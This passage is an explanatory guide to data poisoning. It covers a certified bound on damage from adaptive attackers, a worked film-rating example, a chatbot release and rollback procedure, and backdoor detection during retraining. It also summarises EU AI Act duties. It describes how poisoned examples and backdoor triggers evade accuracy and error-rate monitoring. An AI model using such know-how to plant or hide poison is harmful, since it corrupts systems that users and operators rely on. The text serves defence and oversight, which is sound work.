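Since a new attack may defeat any detector, some researchers try to prove a limit on the damage. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) write in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* that earlier guarantees, including Wang and Feizi's for attacks of limited duration, covered only attackers who choose all their poison in advance. Their own guarantee covers attackers who observe the model after every update and then choose the next malicious record.

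Let θ be the model's current settings, θ′ its settings after one more record z, and ℓ(θ) the damage at θ. For any function λ, the average damage over a long period is at most

the maximum of ℓ(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ),

taken over every possible θ and every z that the attacker may send, where E means the expected value. The bound holds because the changes in λ cancel out over a long period, provided that λ can't grow forever. The difficulty is finding a λ that makes the bound small.

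A running average of film ratings is simple enough to work out by hand. After each rating z, the site changes the average from θ to (1 − η)θ + ηz, where η is small. A share ε of the ratings is malicious, each at most r stars above the honest mean. Let the damage D be how far the running average is above the honest mean, and let λ = D/η. The formula then simplifies to εr.

If honest viewers give a film three stars on average, a malicious rating can be at most two stars above that average. If 5 per cent of ratings are malicious, the attacker can raise the long-run average by at most 0.1 stars, regardless of when the ratings are submitted. If 40 per cent are malicious, as with film 812, the limit is 0.8 stars. A site-wide guarantee is therefore of little use for a film whose ratings come largely from attackers.

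Bose and colleagues calculated bounds on the damage that poisoning 1 to 5 per cent of the training data could do to simple classifiers that separate two kinds of image. None of the three attacks they tried exceeded these bounds. They also used the bounds to choose safer training settings, and tested this on a simple model that predicts how helpful or correct people will find a chatbot's response.

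ServiceNow, one of the researchers' employers, says in its summary, *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning*, that the framework can protect the reward models used to train AI systems. The experiments support this only for a linear reward model, which multiplies each feature of a response by a weight and adds the results. The paper leaves deep learning, and therefore most modern chatbots, to future work.

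### A release procedure

No proof yet covers a large chatbot, so its operator has to rely on tests. A cautious release could follow these steps:

1. Test the new model on a fixed set of questions whose answers staff have verified. Keep the questions and answers out of the training data.
2. Give the same questions to the model in service, and read every answer that has changed from right to wrong.
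3. Test the targets that received flagged or unusual feedback, using several wordings of each question.
4. Release the new model to a small share of users, such as 1 per cent, and compare it with the old one.
5. Store each version together with a list of its training records, the filter settings and the test results.
6. If a serious problem appears, restore an earlier version and retrain without the flagged records.

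In step 4, the operator shouldn't rely only on likes and dislikes, because attackers can vote during the trial too. Staff can check a sample of the answers as well. A small trial also reveals little about rare questions. If one passenger a week asks about the night ferry, a trial with 1 per cent of passengers will include that question about once every two years.

The version to restore depends on when the attack began. Suppose the transport company releases a version each month, each trained from the previous one, and discovers in March that an attack began in early January. Restoring February's version would keep some of the poison. The company should go back to December's version and train it on the later feedback, without the flagged records. December's version may give outdated answers in the meantime, so staff may prefer to correct a single dangerous answer by hand while the new model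 trains.

Retraining without the flagged records also tests whether they caused the wrong answer. If the model stops giving that answer, they probably did. If it continues, the filter may have missed other malicious records, or the cause may be something else. Training can give slightly different results each time, so the operator should repeat it at least once if resources allow.

### What an overall score can hide

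A fixed test can easily miss an attack on one target. Suppose the transport assistant answers 80 per cent of 2,000 test questions correctly. The standard error, which measures how much this result would typically vary with a different random set of questions, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 2,000) = 0.009,

or 0.9 percentage points. A single changed answer alters the score by only 0.05 points. If the assistant has 100,000 targets and each test question covers a different one, a random test has only a 2 per cent chance of including the attacked target at all.

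Comparing the two versions' individual answers is more useful than comparing their overall accuracy. Suppose the new version gets 30 questions wrong that the old one got right, and 20 right that the old one got wrong. Accuracy falls only from 80 to 79.5 per cent, but staff can read the 30 new mistakes in about an hour. If one of them is about bus 14, they can look at the votes that may have caused it.

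The operator can extend this comparison to all 100,000 targets because it doesn't need verified answers to detect changes. A program can compare the claims in the old and new answers, and staff can start by reviewing changed answers whose targets received suspicious votes. For the film site, the program can list the films whose predicted ratings have changed most. To catch slow attacks, the operator should also compare the new model with one from a year ago.

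Even testing every target can miss a backdoor, since ordinary questions don't contain the trigger. Yudin, Reddy and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, describe a similar problem in systems that detect hacking and malicious apps. An attacker can leave the labels of poisoned examples correct, so monitoring for a rising error rate may not reveal the attack. A few poisoned examples can also go unnoticed among legitimate ones that look unusual because normal behaviour has changed.

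Yudin and colleagues add random noise to an input and measure how much the model's output changes. They expect the output to change most when the input contains a trigger, because noise can damage the trigger and reverse the model's decision. They describe their results as preliminary. An operator could try something similar with a chatbot by slightly rewording suspicious questions, but this could work only if the log contains a question with the trigger.

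### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union will legally require some AI systems to be protected against poisoned feedback. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure. If a system keeps learning after release, its developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence future inputs. Where appropriate, they must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. The article doesn't prescribe a detector or an acceptable error rate. It mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust, and such a plan could include a stored earlier version of the model.

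The high-risk category includes systems for certain listed purposes, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI safety components in some regulated products. It would normally include a system that ranks job applicants and learns from recruiters' ratings, but normally not a film recommender or an assistant that answers timetable questions.

According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.
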